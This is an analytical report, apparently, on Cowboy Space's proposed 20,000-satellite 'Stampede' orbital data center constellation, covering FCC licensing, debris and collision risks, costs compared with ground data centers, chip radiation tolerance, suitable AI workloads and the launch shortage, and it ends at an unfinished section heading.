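| | Old rules | New rules, in a processing round | New rules, outside one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First satellite | No separate deadline | No separate deadline | 7 years |
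| 10% of satellites | No separate deadline | No separate deadline | 9 years |
| 50% | 6 years | 6 years | 12 years |
| 100% | 9 years | 9 years | 14 years |
| Bond | Rises to $5 million | $10 million, shrinking as satellites launch | None |

Cowboy Space could therefore get most of what it wants without a waiver. The FCC gave SpaceX the longer deadlines even though SpaceX, like Cowboy Space, had applied under the old rules.

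Even those deployment deadlines would be hard to meet. If Cowboy Space got its license in April 2027, it would need one working satellite by April 2034, 2,000 by 2036, 10,000 by 2039 and all 20,000 by 2041. Missing the first deadline would end the license, and missing a later one would limit the constellation to the satellites already in orbit and their replacements.

The 2034 deadline falls within the 2032 to 2035 range estimated above for the first working one-megawatt data center. A satellite with fewer chips might still count, since the rule requires 90 days of operation in line with the license. The 2036 deadline is the bigger obstacle. If Big Iron starts flying in 2031, the growth rates used above give 13 to 62 launches by the end of 2035. Without a waiver or an extension, the license would shrink from 20,000 satellites to a few dozen, and the company would have to apply again for more.

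### What the FCC has decided so far

SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) on January 30, 2026, and the FCC accepted the application for review five days later (FCC, 2026). It approved SpaceX's one million orbital data centers on November 25, 294 days after accepting the application. At the same pace, Cowboy Space would get its answer in early April 2027. Five American companies plan orbital data centers, and only SpaceX had approval by late November, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026).

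The FCC approved SpaceX's plan over objections from Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society, according to Slashdot's *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites* (2026). Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) says SpaceX must report twice a year on how many satellites it has deployed and removed from operation. Pultarova's *Pollution and collision risks* (2026) reports that opponents are looking for ways to overturn the approval. If they succeed, Cowboy Space's application could slow down too.

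SpaceX also had the advantage of already operating thousands of satellites. In January 2026 the FCC licensed 7,500 more Starlink satellites of a design that had never flown. It cited the "real-world performance" of earlier ones, according to ISS Tracker's *FCC approves 7,500 additional Starlink satellites*. Even then it postponed a decision on another 14,988, which were meant for orbits above 600 km, SatNews reported. Cowboy Space has one test satellite and wants to fly its entire constellation above that height.

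*The FCC Asked Cowboy Space How Big Its Satellites Are* (SatNews, 2026) suggests that the agency also had basic questions about the design. SatNews published the article on September 13, six weeks before the company presented the 132 by 73 m version.

The FCC has an estimated 85% chance of licensing at least part of Stampede by the end of 2027. Under the new rules, the FCC presumes that a compliant application serves the public interest, and it can grant a license before settling the debris review.

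### Small risks multiplied by 20,000

The most useful objections come from the Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit that works on the long-term use of space. In *SWF Filing* (2026), submitted in July, it asked the FCC to deny or postpone every waiver the company requested until the company supplies more technical detail. Cowboy Space had never operated a constellation, and it said in its application only that it "will design its satellites to comply" with the disposal rules. The foundation argued that the rules require a numerical assessment of debris, collisions and casualties.

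It also argued that limits written for single satellites don't keep a huge fleet safe. The table multiplies three rates from the filing by the number of satellites. The 350-satellite column uses the high end of the estimate above for launches by the end of 2040.

| Rate for each satellite | 350 satellites | 20,000 satellites | Each year, with 4,000 replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% success in disposal | 3.5 dead satellites | 200 | 40 |
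| 1-in-1,000 chance of a collision | 0.35 collisions | 20 | 4 |
| 1-in-10,000 chance of a casualty on the ground | 0.035 casualties | 2 | 0.4 |

The collision and casualty figures assume that every satellite only just meets the limit, so a better design would do less harm. With two expected casualties, the chance of at least one is 86% (1 − e⁻²). The disposal figure may be too optimistic for a new company with a complicated satellite. If 5% of the satellites failed before disposal, 1,000 would be left in orbit.

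Other groups also objected. The Center for Space Environmentalism (CSE) commented on the application and then replied to the company's "consolidated opposition", a single response to its critics, according to the filings listed on the website that hosts CSE's *FAA NPRM Waiver of Environmental Rules at Launch Sites* (2026). *'Reckless' space-based data centers lack environmental review, drawing criticism* (Gohd, 2026) reports that environmental and scientific organizations want federal environmental reviews of all space-based data center projects.

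### The case for granting the waivers

Cowboy Space argues that bonds and milestones exist to stop companies from hoarding radio spectrum, and that Stampede would communicate mainly by laser. Because one satellite is enough to start service, it says, the fleet should grow with demand "rather than artificially forcing deployment", as quoted in Via Satellite's *Cowboy Space Files for 20,000-Satellite Constellation for Data Center Services*. The point is also fair on safety grounds, because a deadline that pushes a company to launch thousands of satellites before it has fixed problems with the first ones would make orbit more dangerous.

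The spectrum argument is only partly convincing, because the FCC's definition of hoarding covers "spectrum and orbital resources". A company with permission for 20,000 satellites could discourage others from using the same orbits, even if it launches few of them. But refusing Cowboy Space after approving a million satellites for SpaceX would mostly protect SpaceX. Cowboy Space also has to return to the FCC with a finished design before starting service, which gives the agency another chance to examine the risks.

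The Secure World Foundation suggests licensing the constellation in phases, with each expansion depending on how well the earlier satellites perform. This looks like the best compromise. Cowboy Space is unlikely to launch more than a few hundred satellites by 2040, so a first phase of that size would hardly slow it down, and the main drawback would be having a smaller licensed constellation to show investors.

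### Collisions at 700 to 1,000 km

Each satellite would be an unusually large target for debris. The wings and separate radiators estimated above cover about 5,000 square metres per satellite, or 100 square kilometres for the whole fleet. The wings would fly mostly edge-on, so the collision estimate here assumes that 2,000 square metres of each satellite faces oncoming debris. It also assumes that tracked debris, usually pieces at least 10 cm across, strikes each square metre once in 50,000 years, a plausible rate for the crowded orbits near 850 km. Debris would then strike a satellite that never manoeuvred about once every 25 years. To reduce the chance of a strike to 1 in 1,000 over five years, the satellite would have to avoid 99.5% of those strikes.

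Most strikes would tear a hole in a thin wing, and the satellite would lose some power. A strike on the body would be much worse. In 2009 two satellites with a combined mass of about 1.5 tons collided at 790 km and left about 2,000 tracked fragments. A Stampede satellite might weigh 20 tons. Its body would expose about 100 square metres to debris, so without avoidance there would be around 40 body strikes a year across a full fleet (20,000 × 100 ÷ 50,000).

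Debris between 1 and 10 cm is mostly too small to track and avoid. If it is ten times as common as tracked debris, it would hit the body of about one satellite in ten over five years. Many of these hits would pass through empty propellant tanks without much effect, but some would disable the satellite. These losses would make it difficult to dispose of 99% of the satellites successfully, even with reliable hardware.

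A dead satellite would then stay in orbit for a long time. The table is based on average air density and a 20-ton satellite that tumbles with its wings open, giving it an average cross-section of 2,500 square metres. The compact object has a cross-section of 0.01 square metres per kilogram, which is typical of ordinary satellites.

| Starting altitude | Dead satellite with open wings | Compact object |
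|---|---|---|
| 700 km | About 4 years | About 50 years |
| 850 km | About 30 years | About 300 years |
| 1,000 km | About 100 years | More than 1,000 years |

The wings help bring a failed satellite down by adding drag. If they never opened, or broke off, the heavy body would stay in orbit for centuries. FCC rules require disposal within five years of the end of a mission, so the company can't rely on drag above about 700 km. Flying at the bottom of its altitude range would make failures much less harmful, but eclipses would last longer.

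Stampede would have enough room if it had these orbits to itself. With 50 km between satellites, a ring around the Earth at 850 km holds about 900, so 20,000 satellites would fill 22 rings. Spread over the company's 300 km altitude range, the rings would be about 14 km apart. But *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) reports that SpaceX has permission to operate between 500 and 1,002 km. If SpaceX put a tenth of its million satellites in the same range and the same plane, the rings would be only 2.3 km apart.

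If half the fleet flew north on the dawn side of Earth and half on the dusk side, as suggested above for eclipses, the two halves would meet almost head-on at about 15 km per second, so they would need separate altitudes.

Safe operation depends on operators sharing accurate satellite positions. The new FCC rules require them to do so and to act on collision warnings. NASA also wanted the safety reports to include more about high-risk events and released debris, but the FCC declined for now. *SpaceX's million-satellite plan sparks fears of collisions in space* (Greenwood, 2026) reports a European Space Agency warning that a chain reaction of collisions could eventually make some orbits too dangerous to use.

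### Bringing down a steel rocket stage

Combining the stage and satellite helps limit debris, because each launch leaves one large object in orbit instead of two. Falcon 9's upper stage can usually use leftover propellant to deorbit into the ocean within hours of launch. But Big Iron's upper stage would stay up for five years, by which time any leftover oxygen and methane would have boiled away, so it couldn't deorbit the same way.

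Each satellite would have to avoid exploding. In August 2024 the upper stage of a Chinese Long March 6A broke up at about 810 km and left hundreds of tracked pieces. Cowboy Space could vent the propellant tanks soon after reaching orbit, but the cooling loop would hold pressurized ammonia for as long as the chips run.

Stainless steel melts at around 1,400°C, while the aluminium alloys in most rockets melt at roughly 600°C. The thin tank walls may still melt on the way down, but the engine, the tank ends and thick parts of the racks could reach the ground. NASA's usual method adds a 30 cm margin around each surviving piece to allow for the size of a person, so a piece 1 m square endangers about 2.6 square metres. The Earth has about 16 people per square kilometre, counting the oceans, so the 1-in-10,000 limit allows a total endangered area of 6.2 square metres, which three such pieces would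 exceed. If ten such pieces survived from each satellite, 4,000 uncontrolled re-entries a year would cause about 1.6 casualties a year.

The satellites would therefore probably have to come down in empty ocean. The ammonia thrusters could gradually lower one side of the orbit from 850 km to 250 km. The last step, from 250 km to about 50 km, has to happen in one burn so that the satellite comes down in the right place. That burn has to change the satellite's speed by about 58 m per second.

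For a 20-ton satellite and a 15-minute burn, that requires about 1,300 newtons of thrust. Heating ammonia to produce this thrust at an exhaust speed of 3 km per second would take 1.9 megawatts even with no losses, which is more than the solar wings can supply. Ordinary chemical thrusters could perform the burn with about 500 kg of propellant, which would replace some of the ammonia in the mass table. But they would have to work after five years in orbit, and the satellite would still have to be able to point itself.

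### The upper atmosphere and the night sky

Safe disposal would still put a lot of metal into the upper atmosphere. Disposing of 4,000 satellites a year, at 18.5 to 35.2 tons each, would bring down 74,000 to 141,000 tons. Meteoroids bring in about 12,000 tons a year by one common estimate, and about 1% of that is aluminium. If 1.5 tons of aluminium burned up from each satellite, the fleet would add 6,000 tons a year, about 50 times the natural amount.

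Burning aluminium forms oxide particles that may speed up reactions that destroy ozone. Scientists sampling the stratosphere from aircraft have already found metals from spacecraft in about a tenth of its larger sulfuric acid particles, but they don't yet know how much harm larger amounts would do. A design with steel parts that survive to the ocean would pollute the air less but may be more dangerous to people below. A fleet of 100 satellites would bring down 370 to 700 tons of material a year.

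The effect on astronomy depends heavily on the viewing angle. BlueWalker 3, a test satellite with a 64-square-metre antenna, has appeared as bright as some of the brightest stars. If its peak brightness is scaled up to Stampede's wings and out to 850 km, a Stampede satellite would be about as bright as Jupiter. But the wings would face the Sun, so people on the night side would usually see their unlit backs, and most satellites would look much fainter. Around one solstice, some observers would see the lit side.

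From a place directly under the orbit, about 3,100 of the 20,000 satellites would be above the horizon at once. Near the equator, most would be low in the west by the time the sky was fully dark, but at high latitudes in summer they could remain visible all night. Astronomers searching for asteroids close to the Sun would be affected most, because they have to look low in the sky at twilight. The radiators would also cause a problem for ground-based infrared telescopes, because radiators at 60°C glow most strongly at a wavelength of about 9 micrometres, which those telescopes observe.

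These effects are unlikely to prevent a license. In the SpaceX case, the American Astronomical Society (2026) argued that the satellites would significantly harm federally funded astronomy, and the FCC replied that astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. According to *U.S. approval of giant 'space mirror' satellite alarms astronomers* (Randolph, 2026), the FCC had already approved a test satellite carrying a large mirror in July, in a ruling that left no agency responsible for light pollution from satellites. Unless Congress gives an agency that responsibility, Cowboy Space can largely decide how bright its satellites will be.

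## Would the computing cost less than on the ground?

Stampede's computing would probably cost more than on the ground until Cowboy Space can build and launch everything except the chips for about $10 million per satellite. Its early satellites will likely cost at least twice that. The chips cost about the same in either place, roughly $26 million or more per megawatt, so Cowboy Space can save money in orbit only on power, cooling and buildings.

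### What orbit saves and what it adds

Free sunlight would save an orbital data center only about $4.1 million per megawatt of chips over five years, based on the electricity a ground data center would have to buy. *To Boldly Go*, a cost model from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), assumes that a ground data center pays 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour and runs at 80% of full power. Cooling and power conversion add 35% to its electricity use. On those figures, a megawatt of chips uses about 47,000 megawatt-hours in five years (43,800 hours × 0.8 × 1.35).

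A satellite also needs no land or building. Nishball and colleagues put the infrastructure of a grid-connected data center at $12 to $15 million per megawatt. That infrastructure lasts about 15 years, so a satellite that works for five years replaces a third of its value, or $4 to $5 million per megawatt.

Skipping the wait for a grid connection is also worth money. In the same model, opening a 200 MW data center six months early is worth $400 to $500 million, or $2.0 to $2.5 million per megawatt. But ground data centers can also skip the wait by installing their own gas turbines, for a total of $15 to $20 million per megawatt. Nishball and colleagues also expect chips to be scarcer than power for the next few years, and Cowboy Space's satellites need the same chips.

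To get these savings, the company has to pay for launches and hardware that survives in orbit, and it can't repair anything that breaks. Investors may also want a higher return for the extra risk. Nishball and colleagues use a cost of capital of 15% a year for orbit and 10.3% for the ground. On $25.6 million of chips paid off over five years, that difference adds about $4.2 million, which cancels the entire electricity saving.

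### What the cost models find

Forethought makes the best-documented case that orbit could become cheaper. It models the five-year cost of a gigawatt of computing in three ground scenarios and three orbital ones. All six totals include $25.6 billion for computing hardware, which the last column excludes.

| Scenario | Total ($ billion) | Without computing hardware ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | 37.6 | 12.0 |
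| Ground, own solar power with gas backup | 36.8 | 11.2 |
| Ground, off-grid with enough batteries to run without backup | 42.5 | 16.9 |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | 48.2 | 22.6 |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | 35.0 | 9.4 |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | 30.3 | 4.7 |

The model spreads the cost of ground buildings over 20 years and replaces the satellites after five years. The orbital scenarios differ in launch price, and the two cheaper ones also assume that engineers make the servers 17% or 54% lighter and run the radiators warmer.

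In the energy part of the model, a solar array like those on SpaceX's Starlink satellites costs about $1,200 and weighs 17.6 kg for each kilowatt it supplies continuously. Launching it at $250 per kilogram brings the total to about $5,600. A ground site with solar panels and gas backup costs $5,590 per kilowatt, about the same. A ground site that relies entirely on solar panels and batteries costs about $20,300 per kilowatt, and batteries account for 69% of that.

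Nishball and colleagues are more cautious. Using 2026 costs, they price a small satellite that carries 16 Nvidia B300 GPUs and uses 30.5 kilowatts. An hour of computing on one GPU costs $10.91 in orbit and $2.49 on the ground, including spare chips to cover failures. In their main scenario, the two costs become equal in about 2040. If ground data centers become much harder to build, the costs come close by the early 2030s. Even in the main scenario, they assume that engineers largely solve the radiation and reliability problems.

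Their figures also suggest that cheap launches alone wouldn't bring the cost down to that of a data center on the ground. Excluding computing hardware, the satellite costs $3.1 million, including $1.6 million for launch. That is about $102 million per megawatt, eight times as much as on the ground. If launches were free, the rest would still cost about $49 million per megawatt, four times the ground figure. Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* reports a smaller gap of about 4.5 times, also before computing hardware, with $75 million per megawatt in orbit and $17 million on the ground. It attributes most of the gap to launch.

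The Boston Consulting Group doubts that computing in orbit will ever be cheaper than on the ground. In *Space-Based Data Centers*, Elbert, Werlé and colleagues (2026) estimate a 20-year cost of $660 to $750 million per megawatt in orbit, compared with $230 to $300 million on the ground. They expect the extra cost of orbit to fall to about 50% over the next decade, and to 10% if launches become very cheap and few satellites fail.

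Elbert and colleagues' model and Forethought's disagree in large part because they treat chips differently. In Elbert and colleagues' model, GPUs make up about half of the orbital cost, or $330 to $375 million, more than the entire ground data center costs. The model must therefore have the orbital operator buying many more chips than a ground operator, presumably because a failed satellite takes all its chips with it. Forethought assumes equal spending on chips in orbit and on the ground. Which model is closer depends on how often whole satellites fail, and nobody has flown enough of these satellites to know.

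Turyshev estimates that an orbital operator could spend $250 to $1,000 per kilogram on building and launching a satellite and still compete with data centers on the ground. The estimate is based on ground infrastructure costing $10 to $40 million per megawatt and a satellite weighing 40 tons per megawatt. For a 20-ton Stampede satellite, the limit would be twice as high. The comparison favors orbit, though, because it weighs the full price of a long-lived building against that of a satellite that might last five years.

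Other estimates of the break-even launch price are similar. Quartz (2026) reports that Google's researchers put it at about $200 per kilogram, and that Citigroup expects launch prices to fall to about $100 by 2040. Starcloud's chief executive puts break-even at about $500, according to the research firm Sacra, but his company is raising money to build orbital data centers.

### What one satellite can afford to cost

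Cowboy Space plans for each Stampede satellite to provide one megawatt, so every $1 billion per gigawatt in Forethought's figures equals $1 million per satellite. To match the cost of the three ground scenarios, Cowboy Space could spend $11 to $17 million per satellite on everything except computing hardware, including the rocket stage, the launch, the solar array and the radiators.

Chip failures reduce that allowance. At the 9% yearly loss used earlier, a satellite loses 38% of its computing capacity in five years, so Forethought adds roughly 40% to the cost of the other hardware. A ground operator would also have to buy replacement chips, but could reuse its power and cooling equipment. Dividing the allowance by 1.4 leaves about $8 to $12 million per satellite.

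The 40% is a reasonable middle figure. Average capacity over the five years would be about 80% of the original, so the company would need 25% more satellites to match a ground data center's total output. Matching the ground data center's capacity in the final year would take about 60% more satellites.

At $100 per kilogram, launching 15 tons would cost $1.5 million. Falcon 9 costs far more, at $1,400 to $1,800 per kilogram according to Nishball and colleagues ($21 to $27 million for 15 tons) or $2,700 according to Quartz (about $40 million). The lower figures are probably closer to SpaceX's own cost than to its public price. In 2020 a SpaceX executive said a launch cost the company $28 million, or about $1,650 per kilogram for a 17-ton payload.

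A price per kilogram is an imperfect measure for Big Iron, because the rocket's upper stage is also part of the satellite. Falcon 9's price includes an upper stage that SpaceX throws away, and the customer pays separately for a satellite with its own body. Counting the stage as cargo also makes a launch look cheaper. If a launch carrying 15 tons of equipment cost $20 million, the price would be $1,333 per kilogram, but only $800 to $1,000 if the 5- to 10-ton stage counted too.

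The total cost of the working satellite is a better test. The table below estimates that cost, excluding the computing hardware. The first column uses rocket costs similar to Falcon 9's, and the second assumes that Cowboy Space achieves much cheaper mass production. Cowboy Space has not published any of these costs.

| Part | Falcon-like costs ($ million) | Mass production ($ million) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
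| Upper stage with engine | 10.0 | 3.0 | Falcon 9's costs about $10 million; 70% reduction assumed |
| Share of the first stage | 1.9 | 0.6 | $30 million over 16 flights, or $20 million over 34, assumed |
| Propellant, launch work and refurbishment | 5.0 | 2.0 | Forethought's range for Starship |
| Solar array | 1.4 | 0.9 | Forethought's two designs, at 1.14 MW |
| Radiators and cooling | 2.2 | 0.7 | 4.5% or 2% of Forethought's orbital totals |
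| Lasers, steering, thrusters, shielding and testing | 5.0 | 2.0 | Assumed |
| Total | 25.5 | 9.2 | |

With mass production, the satellite fits within the $8 to $12 million allowance. Launching it would cost $5.6 million, or about $370 per kilogram for 15 tons, well above Forethought's break-even price of $100 per kilogram. Big Iron could still compete with computing on the ground because the $3 million stage also serves as the satellite's body.

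At Falcon-like costs, the satellite would cost more than twice the allowance. Even that estimate may be too low for early satellites, because its array and radiator costs assume mass production. Nishball and colleagues' 2026 figures imply about $49 million per megawatt, excluding launch. The upper stage is the hardest cost to cut. SpaceX built 165 upper stages in 2025, more than Cowboy Space is likely to need in any year before 2040 unless its launch rate grows remarkably fast.

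The chips, at about $26 million, would cost more than the launch in either column. A rocket failure would destroy them, so reliability could matter more than the launch price. If one launch in ten failed, the average loss per launch would be $2.6 million in chips, almost twice the cost of a launch at $100 per kilogram. At Falcon 9's failure rate of about one in 200, the average loss would be about $130,000.

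Small fleets also spread the cost of ground stations over fewer satellites. Turyshev estimates that a station with a laser receiver costs $5 to $50 million. Four stations would add $2 to $20 million per satellite in a fleet of ten, but at most $200,000 per satellite in a fleet of 1,000.

### How long the chips would survive

Radiation gradually builds up electric charge inside a chip's transistors until they stop working properly. Single particles can also flip bits in memory without causing lasting harm to the chip.

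Tests of gradual radiation damage are encouraging for low orbits. Forethought reports that Google exposed its Trillium AI chip to a proton beam and saw the first memory irregularities at an absorbed radiation dose of 2 krad, but no permanent faults up to 15 krad. NASA tested Nvidia GPUs to 6 krad without a permanent failure. A chip behind 10 mm of aluminium at an altitude of 550 km would absorb only about 0.75 krad in five years.

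Cowboy Space plans to fly at 700 to 1,000 km, where radiation is much stronger than in lower orbits. Forethought gives a radiation dose of 1 to 2 krad a year at 800 km and says that the flux of trapped protons changes about tenfold for every 300 km of altitude. The table applies that rule to the company's planned altitudes.

| Altitude | Dose over five years | Time to reach 2 krad |
|---|---|---|
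| 550 km | 0.75 krad | 13 years |
| 700 km | 2.3 to 4.6 krad | 2 to 4 years |
| 850 km | 7 to 15 krad | 8 to 16 months |
| 1,000 km | 23 to 46 krad | 3 to 5 months |

The 1,000 km figures may be too high. Turyshev gives 12 to 20 krad over five years at 1,200 km, behind thinner shielding, which suggests the dose rises more slowly with altitude. His figures still imply about 7 to 9 krad at 850 km. Chips there would probably keep working but might have memory trouble within a couple of years. Flying near 700 km would avoid much of the problem and bring dead satellites down sooner.

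Bit flips look manageable for most work. In low orbit, an Nvidia H100 GPU would have hundreds a day, but error-correcting memory repairs nearly all of them. Forethought estimates 0.01 to 0.1 uncorrectable errors per GPU per year, or 4 to 36 a year for a satellite with 360 GPUs. If the rate rises tenfold at 850 km, the satellite would have an uncorrectable error every one to ten days. A program answering separate requests can rerun any request that fails.

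The best flight evidence comes from a single chip. Starcloud launched an H100 on its Starcloud-1 satellite in November 2025 and used it to train a very small language model. According to Payload, the chip also ran Google's Gemma model. Futurum Group's *Will Starcloud’s Orbital Data Centers Solve NVIDIA’s Terrestrial Energy Crisis?* reports that it worked without any restart failures. The flight shows that an ordinary data center GPU can run in orbit. But a GPU with a 9% yearly failure rate has a 91% chance of surviving its first year, so one surviving chip is little evidence of the actual rate. Starcloud-1 also flies well below Cowboy Space's planned altitude range. *Google Is Moving AI Into Orbit* (Lango, 2026) reports that Google's AI chips have reached orbit too, and they should eventually add to the evidence.

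Forethought's 9% comes from a cluster of 16,384 GPUs that Meta ran on the ground, so it includes almost no allowance for extra failures caused by radiation. But not every fault needs a technician. Nishball and colleagues say 3 to 6% of GPUs a year need hands-on repair, and they allow for 20% spare chips in orbit. The first full Stampede satellite would provide much better data, because at 9% a year about 32 of its 360 GPUs would fail in the first year.

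Nvidia is also developing hardware for orbit. Data Center Frontier links Cowboy Space to Nvidia's Space-1 Vera Rubin module. *Starcloud raised $250mn to buy rockets it cannot yet book* (The Next Web) reports that the module did not yet exist in August 2026. Starcloud hoped to fly it in late 2028, and its engineers were still deciding where to put the shielding. On December 1, Nvidia unveiled Kyber Galaxy, a version of Vera Rubin redesigned with SpaceX for use in space (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*). *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reports that other companies' spacecraft might use it too. If Cowboy Space can buy either product, it avoids much of the redesign, but hardware built in small numbers for space usually costs more than the standard version.

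### How quickly they would become outdated

Chips that survive would still fall behind newer ones. Nvidia says that Vera Rubin produces up to ten times as many tokens (the pieces of text that language models read and write) per megawatt as its previous generation, the GB200 system. That is the seller's best case, but even a fivefold gain would be large. A ground operator can put new racks in an old building and use the same power connection, while a satellite's solar array and radiators can only keep serving the original chips.

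Turyshev estimates the cost of this with a simple formula. If satellites fail at a rate λ and the planned life is T years, each unit of computing costs more by a factor of:

λT / (1 − e^(−λT))

At a failure rate of 10% a year over five years, the factor is 1.27. If new chips also improve by 20% a year, he adds the two rates, which raises the factor to 1.93. The second figure exaggerates orbit's disadvantage, because chips on the ground become outdated too. Old chips in orbit also have the advantage of free electricity, so they are worth running until they fail, whereas a ground operator may switch them off to free up power for newer ones.

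### What work the satellites could do

Stampede is best suited to inference, running a trained AI model to answer requests. Nvidia lists 288 gigabytes of fast memory for each Rubin GPU, so a 72-GPU rack has about 20 terabytes, enough for a very large model. Each satellite could therefore answer requests on its own.

Laser links have more than enough capacity for text. In Turyshev's example, a satellite with a 200-gigabit-per-second laser has a ground station in view 20% of the time, and four stations are available, each under clear skies half the time. After other losses, the link averages about 26 gigabits per second. Nishball and colleagues measured about 5,100 tokens per second from a B300 GPU running DeepSeek R1, so 360 of these GPUs would produce about 1.8 million tokens per second. At about 4 bytes per token, that is 0.06 gigabits per second, or 0.2% of the link's average capacity.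 Video takes much more, and the same link could carry only about 5,000 streams at 5 megabits per second each.

Delay matters more than capacity, and it limits a single satellite to work that can wait. Nishball and colleagues estimate that relaying data between satellites in a large fleet adds 30 to 80 milliseconds each way. That is acceptable for a chatbot but poor for anything that must react instantly.

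Stampede satellites could train small models or adapt existing ones, but they couldn't work together to train the largest. Training a leading model takes many thousands of GPUs that exchange data constantly. Forethought puts today's commercial links between satellites at 1 to 100 gigabits per second, while the connections inside one Vera Rubin rack carry about 2 million gigabits per second. Experts disagree about how well training suits space. Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* reports that the real estate firm JLL considers space better for training models than for answering queries, because training uses a lot of energy and isn't urgent.

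### Who might pay more

A Stampede satellite would struggle to cover its costs if it charged the same prices as data centers on the ground. Nishball and colleagues estimate that large AI cloud contracts bring in $12 to $13 million a year per megawatt. With average capacity at 80%, a satellite would earn about $10 million a year. The mass-produced version costs $34.8 million with its chips. Paying that off over five years at 15% would cost $10.4 million a year, so the satellite would roughly break even before the cost of ground stations and staff. With Falcon-like costs, the payments would rise to $15.2 million a year, and customers would have to pay about 50% more than on the ground.

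Elbert and colleagues identify three kinds of work that could justify higher prices or suit orbit especially well:

- **Inference that can wait**, such as translating archives or generating video. They expect this to be 40 to 45% of the AI data center market by 2030. But these customers have little reason to pay extra, because a ground data center can do the same work.
- **Sensitive government data** that must not pass through foreign networks. The US government is the most likely buyer. Other countries may hesitate, because Stampede would be under American jurisdiction.
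- **Data collected in space**, such as satellite images. Processing them in orbit means sending down only the results, which saves time when a customer is looking for a wildfire or a missile launch.

Processing data that satellites collect has the clearest reason to be done in orbit, but there may be too little of it to occupy a large fleet. Planet, which runs one of the biggest imaging constellations, collects roughly 30 terabytes a day, or 350 megabytes per second. If one GPU can analyse 50 megabytes of images per second, seven GPUs could keep up, and a Stampede satellite would have 360. Military radar and video would need more computing, but probably not thousands of satellites.

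Security could attract some buyers. Forethought argues that AI models would be harder to steal from orbit because no employee or intruder could touch the hardware, though hackers could still attack the ground stations. The satellites would also be easier to destroy than data centers on the ground, so they may appeal to an AI company protecting a valuable model, but not to an army that needs its computers to survive a war.

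### The cost of the whole fleet

The computing hardware for 20,000 satellites would cost about $512 billion at Forethought's price of $25.6 million per satellite. Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks look more expensive. PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate, and Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* gives prices of up to $8.8 million. At $7.8 to $8.8 million per rack, five racks would cost $39 to $44 million per satellite, or $780 to $880 billion for the fleet. Operators of ground data centers would pay the higher prices too, but those prices would also make each failed launch or dead satellite more expensive for Cowboy Space.

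| Satellites | Computing hardware ($ billion) | Everything else ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 to 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.6 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 2.6 | 3.5 to 7.0 |
| 20,000 | 512 to 880 | 184 to 510 | 696 to 1,390 |

The row for ten satellites uses only Falcon-like costs, because a company building only ten can't mass-produce them. The totals exclude the cost of developing the rocket, building factories and pads, and replacing failed satellites. With a five-year working life, the full constellation would also need $102 to $176 billion of new chips a year. Even ten satellites would cost more than Cowboy Space has raised so far.

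## Is building a rocket a better bet than buying launches?

Buying launches is probably the better bet for Cowboy Space's first few hundred satellites. Rockets are scarce in 2026, but the company's own rocket, Big Iron, is unlikely to fly before 2030, and the shortage may have eased by then. Big Iron would mainly protect the company in case SpaceX has room on Starship but won't sell it to a competitor at a workable price.

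Cowboy Space says it is building its own rocket because it expects launches to stay scarce and SpaceX and Blue Origin to launch their own satellites first. It also says that a rocket stage that becomes the satellite avoids launching duplicate structure. Bhatt told TechCrunch that the big problem was a shortage of rockets and high launch costs, according to a summary by AI Directory. In October, Yaffe told Woodburn that launch capacity was "at a premium right now, if available at all."

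### The launch shortage

Falcon 9 made half of the world's orbital launches in 2025. SpaceX no longer accepts Falcon 9 bookings for flights after the end of 2028, according to Dominik's *A New Era for Space Launch?* (2026). Earlier flights are also hard to get. In March, SpaceX's head of commercial sales described the schedule as "packed" through 2028 and "very busy" in 2029, according to Via Satellite's *Launchers Cite Busy Manifests and Scarcity as Commercial Demand Grows* (2026).

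By September, executives at a conference in Paris were saying privately that it was effectively impossible to buy a Falcon 9 for any commercial mission (Foust, 2026, *Coming to terms with the end of the Falcon 9*). SpaceX plans to keep the rocket for special missions, such as carrying NASA crews and national security satellites.

Other rockets can't fill the gap yet. New Glenn exploded on its pad in May 2026 and won't return until early 2027. Blue Origin traced the explosion to a valve in one of the rocket's BE-4 engines, according to The Space Review. Vulcan uses the same engine, so booking both rockets gives a customer less protection than it seems. A Vulcan failure in November destroyed 40 satellites for Amazon Leo, Amazon's internet network, SatNews reports. Arianespace hopes to double its launch rate, but only to seven or eight a year.

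The launch shortage is serious enough that AST SpaceMobile, which already has satellites in orbit and phone companies as partners, is also building a rocket. At the rocket's unveiling, Avellan said AST could not get enough launches on time, according to Foust.

But the supply of launches could grow a lot before Big Iron is ready. SpaceX has said it makes sense to move its engineers from Falcon to Starship once Starship is "flying reliably several times per week", according to Starlust's *SpaceX plans on 'winding down Falcon' once Starship becomes operational*. Three Starship flights a week with 150 tons each would lift about 23,400 tons a year, more than eight times the roughly 2,800 tons that Falcon 9's 165 flights in 2025 could have lifted at 17 tons each. Neutron, Terran R and Nova could also enter service before 2030.

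Orbital data centers could use up much of that new capacity. If Starship can carry 100 tons to a high polar orbit, three flights a week would lift 15,600 tons a year. At 20 tons per megawatt, that is less than one gigawatt of computing. SpaceX alone has permission for a million satellites. Starship could also be late. The Journal of Space Commerce advises companies to work out which of their plans would fail if there were a delay of 18 to 24 months.

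Launch capacity will most likely be severely short until about 2029, then grow substantially, with most of it belonging to SpaceX. Cowboy Space is therefore right that launches are scarce in 2026, but its rocket would probably arrive after the shortage had eased.

### Would SpaceX launch a competitor's satellites?

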